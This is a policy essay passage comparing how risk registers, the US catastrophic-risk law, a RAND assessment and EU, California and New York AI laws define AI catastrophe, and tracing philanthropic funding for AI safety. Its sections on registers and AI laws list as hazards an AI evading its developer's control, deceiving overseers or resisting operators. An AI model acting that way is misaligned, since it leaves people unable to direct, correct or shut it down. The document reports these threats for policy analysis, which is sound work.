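| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

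Likelihood means the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. To judge how likely an attack is, officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. To measure impact, they score seven kinds of harm, including damage to essential services, the environment and Britain's international relations, and combine the scores into one number.

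The top score for deaths starts at just over 1,000, far below any threshold for a global catastrophe. A pandemic that killed 2,000 people and one that killed everyone would both score 5. This matters little to emergency planners, whose plans assume that some people survive, but the scores cannot be used to distinguish an existential risk from a very bad accident. The word "reasonable" also excludes most of the outcomes that Leslie, Bostrom and Ord wrote about.

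### Why AI has no score

AI was in the 2023 register but had no score. The government distinguishes acute risks, which are events that may need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which gradually wear down the economy, national security or people's way of life. It classed AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change, organised crime and antibiotic resistance. The main examples of harm from AI were more misinformation and, if AI is "handled improperly", a less competitive economy.

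The classified assessment behind that edition dates from autumn 2022, about when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then officials had stopped scoring chronic risks alongside acute ones, partly because emergency planners found a list of emergencies easier to use. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives a second reason, that assessments based on probability work less well for systemic, enduring dangers. Asking how likely a dam is to collapse in the next five years is useful, but the same question makes little sense for climate change, which is already happening.

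This reasoning suits some AI dangers much better than others. Misinformation and job losses build up gradually, but an AI escaping its makers' control could be a single event on a specific date. What Kasirzadeh calls an "accumulative" catastrophe is a chronic risk, and the "decisive" kind is an acute one.

Officials could in principle score a decisive catastrophe. If the risk were spread evenly over time, Ord's 1 in 10 chance over a century would be about 0.5 per cent over five years, a likelihood score of 2, and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent by 2100 would be about 0.02 per cent, a score of 1. Both would score 5 for impact. However, the risk is probably not spread evenly, and a department would have to defend its scenario as "reasonable" without any precedent and when experts disagree enormously. Yet the register does score a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, which has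 never led to a nuclear war, so a lack of precedent cannot fully explain the omission.

In July 2025 the UK government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a separate assessment of 26 chronic risks. It reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another, but did not estimate probabilities. The AI entry is about "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable models that can do many kinds of task. It covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, lost jobs, lower tax revenue and a possible arms race. A diagram links AI to two acute risks, because people could use it to design biological weapons or carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks. The entry does not discuss an AI that resists its operators.

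In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which did include loss of control. The government therefore listed such scenarios but kept them separate from its plans for emergencies.

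The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it contains 87 single risks and eight linked scenarios. The seven new risks are:

- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a "digital resilience failure", based on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024
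- interference in democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

AI is still classed as a chronic risk and has no score. But departments responsible for an acute risk must now show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to it and make it worse. For example, a department assessing the risk of an attack on the water supply must consider whether AI makes such an attack more likely. Defence Online (2026), a trade publication, reported that the new edition reflects a growth in cyber attacks that AI is accelerating.

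AI can therefore affect many scores without having its own, much as it does in the work of researchers who classify risks by weaknesses in society. Loss of control fits this arrangement badly, because no acute risk on the list covers it. The government would probably answer that it prepares for consequences that many disasters share. Hospitals need generators whatever cuts off the power, so plans for a grid failure would also help if an AI caused one. This answer is good for a limited attack but weaker for the intelligent opponent that Armstrong described.

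### The American Act of 2022

The United States has definitions of existential and global catastrophic risk in its law. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) began as a bill by the Republican Rob Portman and the Democrat Gary Peters, who introduced it in June. Congress passed a revised version that December, as part of the annual defence bill. The U.S. Code now contains three definitions:

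- An existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction".
- A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".
- Global catastrophic and existential threats are those that could cause the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or significant harm to human civilisation.

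The first definition is narrower than Bostrom's. A permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe under his definition, but at most a global catastrophe under American law. The third is broader than its equivalent in the June bill, which required extinction or worldwide harm to civilisation. As enacted, it could cover an attack that destroyed the American power grid and left other countries unharmed. None of the definitions specifies a number of deaths.

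Congress gave six examples of threats: nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt climate change, and threats "arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", whether intentional or accidental. The law does not name AI. All six were in the June bill, five months before ChatGPT was released.

AI joined the list when officials carried out the law. Congress had told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment. Their staff commissioned one covering six hazards, including AI, from a research centre that the RAND Corporation runs for the department. In a footnote to *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) explain that they took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology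 under pandemics. The report has no chapter on nanotechnology, which Bostrom had ranked first in 2002.

Their reading is sensible, but it leaves AI's place on the list less secure than that of asteroids, which Congress named. Officials less worried about AI could interpret the phrase differently next time. That may not happen soon, because the law requires a new report only every ten years after the first, which was due in December 2023. That interval is very long for AI, though it is reasonable for supervolcanoes.

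Congress also changed who would do the work. The June bill gave it to the President and a new committee that included the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve. The final law gave it to the officials who handle disasters and left the director and the chair off the list of people those officials must consult.

### What RAND found

Willis and colleagues searched research databases for unclassified studies of each hazard and summarised what they found, rather than surveying experts or running a forecasting tournament. For each hazard, they described the causes, whether the risk would change over the next decade and, where the evidence allowed, the likelihood and consequences. They used the threshold of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars as only one measure among several, because it seemed to them to leave out slow processes and harms such as the weakening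 of governments.

Their summary is far more specific about natural hazards than about AI.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km wide, which could devastate the whole world, hits every 10 million years or so | Geological record and astronomical observations | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | One of the largest eruptions about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen; less clear what they do to the whole world | Steady or falling |
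| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Rising |
| Pandemics | No single figure; human behaviour makes them likelier | Strong for natural pandemics, little for engineered ones or laboratory accidents | Rising |
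| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Too uncertain to say by how much it will change |

The likelihoods describe different things. One eruption of the largest kind every 15,000 years means a 0.7 per cent chance of one per century, but most such eruptions might not cause a global catastrophe. The figure for climate change is the likelihood of reaching a certain temperature, not the likelihood of deaths.

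Willis and colleagues thought the most significant danger from AI was that it would amplify other risks, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They also thought it could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might lead to "human disempowerment". Their chart shows "unaligned artificial general intelligence" separately from the effects of AI on existing risks, so they included both the sudden catastrophe that worried Bostrom and the gradual one that Kulveit and his co-authors described a few months later.

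Willis and colleagues gave no probability for AI in the summary. They explained that the likelihood depends on many things, including what people decide about the safety and use of AI. Nuclear war also depends on human decisions, but for that hazard they reported the range of published estimates, even though it was almost uselessly wide. Pamlin, with equally little evidence, published a range of 0 to 10 per cent for AI in 2015. Willis and colleagues ran less risk of making a guess look authoritative, but they give little help on AI to an official who has to rank the six hazards.

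They recommended detailed plans only for risks with adequate evidence, and more research and flexible planning for the rest. For AI, the measures they listed were building trustworthy systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions and being able to withdraw a system that causes harm. They wrote that response and recovery was not applicable to AI because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. AI is the only one of the six hazards without an entry in that category. For supervolcanoes, by contrast, nobody knows a credible way to prevent an eruption, but people can evacuate and store supplies.

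This leaves a disaster agency with little to do about AI, since its main work is response and recovery. It is also hard to reconcile with their own findings. If the main danger of AI is that it makes pandemics and nuclear war worse, then the food and medical stockpiles they suggest for those disasters are also a response to AI.

The academic lists influenced this work. Willis and colleagues discuss Bostrom's 2002 definition at length and cite the forecasting tournament's definition of extinction. The people they thanked for advice include RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who had once worked at Bostrom's institute. The government's assessment is therefore not a fully independent check on the earlier catalogues, though its compilers largely rejected the catalogues' numbers.

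### Hazards inside the AI laws

AI laws contain short hazard lists and require companies to act on them. An early American example was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It addressed models that could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier to produce, enable powerful cyber attacks, or evade human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later rules include the same three dangers.

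The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply. Those that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents of these kinds easier or more harmful.
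- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules.

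California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a numerical threshold. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

1. The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
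2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyber attack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce these risks. Developers must report serious incidents, including loss of control, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. Britain lists loss of control in its science department's register, not in its register for emergencies.

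New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its threshold for a "critical harm" was 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Amendments in 2026 replaced most of its definitions with wording close to California's, including the threshold of more than 50 people. The law takes effect in January 2027.

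These lists count as AI risks several dangers that the earlier catalogues listed separately. In Ord's table, the AI entry covers only unaligned AI, so a terrorist attack with a virus designed by an aligned AI would fall under engineered pandemics. California and the EU would count the same attack as an AI risk. The British register instead treats AI as something that makes a biological attack worse. Both arrangements are useful, because a health department needs to know how AI changes the threat from pathogens, while an AI company can control only what its own models do. But adding the probabilities from the two kinds of list would count the AI-designed virus twice.

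### Fifty people or ten million

The thresholds in these lists differ enormously, although all of them mark out a "catastrophe" or something close to one.

| List | People harmed | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
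| New York, as amended in 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| UK register, top impact score | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million killed | $10 trillion |
| Global Challenges Foundation | A tenth of humanity killed, about 800 million | – |
| US Act of 2022 | No number | No number |
| EU code of practice | No number | No number |

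Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold for deaths in a global catastrophe is 200,000 times California's threshold for casualties. An incident that killed 51 people would score 3 out of 5 for deaths in the British register. The London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people, met California's threshold but fell far below Bostrom and Ćirković's.

The purposes also differ. Bostrom and Ćirković were deciding what to put in a book, while California's legislators were deciding when a company must take precautions. If a duty applied only to disasters with ten million deaths, a company could easily dismiss it as irrelevant to its products. The safeguards overlap too, since a model that refuses to help make a virus that would kill fifty people will probably refuse to help make one that could kill millions.

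A low threshold can also distract people, because a company could satisfy the law by concentrating on crimes and attacks of a familiar size, which are easier to test for than a system that hides its intentions. The laws in California and New York reduce this problem by counting only certain kinds of harm, including loss of control, so ordinary accidents involving AI do not qualify no matter how many people they hurt.

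These lists also exclude some dangers that the catalogues take seriously. Gradual disempowerment would not be a "single incident" under California's law, and no company would have to report it. The EU's entry on manipulation comes closer, but it covers what one model can do, not what happens when millions of firms replace their workers. Military uses are also largely excluded, because the EU's Act does not apply to AI systems used solely for military or national security purposes, and California's definition leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. These rules therefore mostly do not cover the use of AI in nuclear command, which worries both the Bulletin's board and the Global Challenges Foundation.

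## What happened to funding and attention

Donors have paid for research on AI hazards since 2015, and California and the EU now make companies spend money on them too. If the lists had directed the donors' money, the hazards near the top of the lists should have gained the most. This happened with one small group of donors, but hardly at all with everyone else.

### Spending by hazard

No single source tracks all funding for work on catastrophic risk, so any series has to combine figures that count different things. The amounts below are in millions of US dollars, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

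| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | Nuclear security | Climate mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 | – | 72.9 | – |
| 2018 | – | – | 83.7 | – |
| 2019 | 40 | – | 49.8 | 1,700 |
| 2020 | 10–50 | – | 33.5 | under 3,000 |
| 2021 | – | – | 27.2 | – |
| 2023 | 46 | – | – | 4,800 |
| 2024 | 168 | 30 | – | 6,000 |
| 2025 | 351 | 65 | – | – |
| 2026 | over 1,000 expected | over 150 so far | – | – |

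The AI column starts with rough estimates. The 2017 figure covers all spending on AI safety, the 2019 figure covers only spending by effective altruists, and the 2020 range is Ord's. From 2023 the column covers one funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The AI figures for 2024 to 2026 and the biosecurity figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). These figures leave out spending by governments, which spend billions on biosecurity.

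AI safety funding has clearly grown, but the table exaggerates the growth. The 2023 figure is the sum of published grants, while the 2024 figure is the funder's own total, which probably includes grants it never published. The later figures are also commitments, some of which cover several years, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. But even a generous correction would leave a large increase. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, nearly equals its 2024 total.

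The nuclear column comes from *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* (2022), a forecasting question that uses figures from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of foundation grants. The 2021 figure may be too low because foundations often report grants late.

ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2024* (2025) reports that foundations' giving to limit climate change nearly tripled between 2019 and 2023. The 2024 figure and the ceiling for 2020 come from ClimateWorks' *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* and seem to count only foundations. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) includes individual donors, which raises the 2024 total to between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion, or about 2.1 per cent of all giving worldwide.

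Asteroids have no column because governments pay for nearly all the work on them. NASA was spending about $4 million a year on its search for asteroids in 2008, and roughly $150 million a year on planetary defence by 2020. The later spending included a spacecraft that deliberately hit a small asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit.

### Money beside rank

| Hazard | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe | Recent money | Whose money |
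|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | One funder |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Over $150 million so far in 2026 | The same funder |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | About $42 million a year, forecast in 2022 | All private foundations |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | $11.7–18.4 billion in 2024 | Foundations and individuals |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | About $150 million a year around 2020 | NASA |

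Society does not spend according to Ord's ranking. Ord gave climate change and nuclear war the same chance of ruining humanity's future, yet climate change gets roughly 300 to 400 times as much philanthropic money. The obvious reason is that most climate donors are concerned about harm that warming already does, such as drought, rather than extinction. Asteroids are near the bottom of Ord's table, but NASA spends more on them than foundations spend on nuclear security, probably because astronomers know how to find asteroids and engineers have an idea how to deflect them.

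Spending by donors close to effective altruism matches the order of Ord's two largest named risks. Coefficient Giving spends most on AI and much less on biosecurity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave 86 per cent of its 2025 money to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). This does not show that Ord's numbers persuaded them, because Open Philanthropy had picked the same two areas four years before he published them.

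It is uncertain how large the whole field of AI safety has become. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, about twenty times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, roughly three to four times the organisation's own commitments for the year. Either other donors gave more than most people suppose, or the estimate includes work that the table leaves out.

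### The donors who left

In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, announced that it would stop funding work on nuclear weapons. It had spent $100 million on this work from 2015 to 2020 and promised $30 million more for 2021 to 2023, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. It had aimed to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. Its board decided that there was no longer "a line of sight" to that goal, as the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports. The association had received MacArthur grants, so it was not neutral, but it presented the board's reason fairly. MacArthur never suggested that the danger had become small.

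In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), Alexandra Toma put private spending on nuclear issues at about $47 million a year. MacArthur gave about $15 million of that, or roughly a third, which is lower than the 45 per cent that Ord mentioned. Toma expected the direct gap left by MacArthur to be only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, planned to give around $10 million. She worried more that experts would leave the field for good, since MacArthur had funded many small organisations with few other backers. The money needed was very small compared with the $63.4 billion a year that she said the US government spends.

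MacArthur's exit cannot explain most of the fall in nuclear funding. Grants peaked in 2018 and had dropped by 60 per cent by 2020, a year before MacArthur announced its decision. Part of the drop may be an accounting effect, if the database records the full value of a multi-year grant in the year it was made.

Other donors have since tried to rebuild the field. In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview Philanthropy and two other funders launched a consortium with $10.2 million to spend over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Its first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. The consortium funded $5.4 million of the more than $68 million in promising proposals, or about 8 per cent, according to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. Promising work on nuclear risk is therefore going unfunded while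 the Bulletin's board has set its Clock closer to midnight than ever. Longview gives special attention to the effects of AI on nuclear forces, so concern about AI now influences how some of the remaining nuclear money is spent.

AI safety also lost a major donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the Future Fund in February 2022. It gave AI safety projects roughly $30 million in about six months. FTX went bankrupt that November, and some recipients had to return their grants. The collapse hurt charities that had counted on money the fund had promised, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*

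### Governments and new fortunes

Public money for AI safety arrived quickly after ChatGPT. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. This was more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in all of 2023. The United States soon set up its own institute with a much smaller budget.

In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists these changes, along with Open Philanthropy's change to Coefficient Giving, as signs that the word "safety" is disappearing from the field's names. Open Philanthropy is a poor example, since its name never included "safety". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the new name reflected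 work for many donors. The organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. About a third of the total went to AI safety, compared with about an eighth in earlier years.

The next source of money is AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer put the pledge at about $38 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put it at $112 billion when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. That is more than a hundred times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake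 that *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued at about $220 billion in May 2026.

Little of this has reached charities yet. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, the pledges are not all legally binding, and a fall in the share price would shrink them. Not all of it will go to AI, and animal welfare groups and charities such as GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, are preparing to receive some. Pollard quotes a historian of philanthropy who thinks that people made rich by AI will give more urgently than those who made earlier fortunes, but that few technology executives have given most of their money away.

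If the money goes to AI safety, many of the researchers who check Anthropic's work will depend on funding from people who own part of Anthropic. METR, which tests AI systems, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and several other groups have no published policy on gifts from employees. Critics expect such donors to favour safety work that does not slow the companies down. Transformer also has a stake in the question, because Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

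### One sentence in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the year's most influential list of risks, a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability or argument. It groups AI with two dangers that governments already take seriously. It omits climate change, which earlier compilers had listed more often than any other danger.

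The statement was linked to the donors, since Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety about $4 million the month before. But many of the signatories had no funding from Open Philanthropy, and their names probably persuaded more officials than any of Bostrom's arguments had. By November the British government had convened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the question of extinction had by then come up in the White House, in 10 Downing Street and in a speech to the European Parliament.

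Academic attention grew earlier but from a low level. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted about 30,000 papers on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. The number published each year roughly quadrupled, but AI safety made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. Their definition covers subjects such as the reliability of ordinary software, so the number of papers on extinction is smaller. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts a record 24 new AI safety organisations in 2024, though many of them have only one to five people.

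Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where much of this began, did not benefit from the boom and closed on 16 April 2024. According to Sandberg's history, its trouble was with the university rather than with donors. The Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. A researcher commenting on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* (2025) pointed out that other groups that study many hazards together, including the Cambridge centre, had shrunk too. Jacco's figures show more money for AI and about the same as before for other catastrophic risks, but they draw on Open Philanthropy's grants and miss some other funders. The money was going to specialists in one hazard, and little of the increase reached people who compared hazards.

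### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics argue that attention to extinction comes at the expense of harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud and lost jobs. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* called for less talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A writer in Undark argued that the leaders of AI companies warn about a distant threat because doing so requires less sacrifice than dealing with present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers. The article adds that rich countries that treat extinction as the most important risk can overlook suffering in poorer ones, such as the effects of misinformation in Kenya.

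Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes the experiments, held in February, May and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject.

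Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms, how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Those who had read about extinction rated AI more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, these participants should also have rated those harms lower.

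| Rating of present harms after reading about extinction | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases. The exception, a drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of present harms, is the only sign of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had planned 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Only the 0.18 increase stayed significant. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

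This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about the media and governments, because participants could rate every danger highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. Participants also read a handful of headlines once and answered soon afterwards, so the experiments cannot show the effects of years of coverage.

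*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutions, funding and expertise. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can hide documented harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts institutions from AI's harms. In this version, the talk creates hype and investment, and the hype draws attention away from the harms. The paper objects that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that excitement about AI need not reduce concern about its harms. It also argues that companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

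The laws give some support to each side. California and the EU require companies to deal with a few severe dangers, and neither law's core list includes bias. But the EU's Act regulates biased decisions in hiring and credit in other provisions, so its legislators did not have to choose between the two. Jacco first thought that AI was reducing philanthropic funding for global health, but no longer endorsed some of those early observations after adding more funders. Coefficient Giving also raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion in July 2026. A critic could reply that the relevant comparison is with research on AI bias and workers' rights, not global health, and none of these figures covers that research.

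### Lists, fortunes or progress

Being on a list was not enough to attract or keep funding. AI ranked high on Bostrom's 2002 list and in the 2008 Oxford survey, yet it attracted almost no money until 2015. Nanotechnology ranked as high or higher in both, but no large donor took it up. Nuclear war lost funding even though it has been on nearly every list since the Cold War.

The lists probably influenced which hazards a few rich people chose to fund. Musk had read Bostrom and Open Philanthropy had compared hazards before either gave money for AI safety in 2015. That was seven years before ChatGPT, so public excitement about chatbots cannot explain how the funding began.

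The wealth of a few donors explains how much money the field received better than it explains why they chose AI. Tuna and Moskovitz could have given their money to nuclear security instead. But once a few donors had chosen AI, the field's income rose and fell with their fortunes, as FTX's collapse showed. A commenter on Jacco's first set of figures calculated that effective altruist funding for long-term and existential risks fell by 13 per cent between 2022 and 2024, while AI was advancing quickly. If progress in AI alone had determined funding, the total should have risen. This evidence is fragile, because Jacco's later figures, which include more funders, contradict the impression of an overall decline.

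Visible progress in AI best explains the timing of funding and attention after 2022. Governments that had largely ignored two decades of lists paid for AI institutes within a year of ChatGPT's release. Coefficient Giving also cites progress as its main reason for the jump in 2026. The head of its AI and biosecurity grants pointed to better models, AI agents that write code and the revenue of AI companies. In the same announcement, the organisation says it is preparing for a wave of new donors, so it expects other people's wealth to matter too. Organisations do not always know or report their real reasons, so its explanation is helpful but not decisive evidence.

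Progress in AI does not explain why so much of the concern was about extinction. Many people who saw ChatGPT for the first time worried mainly about jobs or cheating in schools. The 2023 "Statement on AI Risk" listed AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, as earlier catalogues had done for twenty years.

The three causes are now hard to separate, because the founders of Anthropic became rich through the progress of AI and had long-standing ties to the people who made the lists. Better evidence would have to come from cases where one cause changed and the others did not:

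- **A fortune that changed for unrelated reasons.** Shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022 and then recovered. If Open Philanthropy cut its AI grants in proportion to its other grants, wealth set the amount. If it protected AI, then the staff's view of the danger mattered more.
- **Funders who never used the lists.** Science agencies and foundations with no links to effective altruism could show what progress does by itself. They would have to be truly separate, though. The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy.
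- **Rejected proposals.** If funders turned down AI projects before 2022 and accepted similar ones afterwards, their dated notes would show what had changed their minds.
- **An experiment with real money.** Researchers could give donors lists of hazards that differ only in where AI appears, or whether it appears at all, and ask them to divide a sum between the hazards. Hoes and Gilardi's method would adapt easily to this, and it would test directly whether a hazard's rank on a list changes what people fund.
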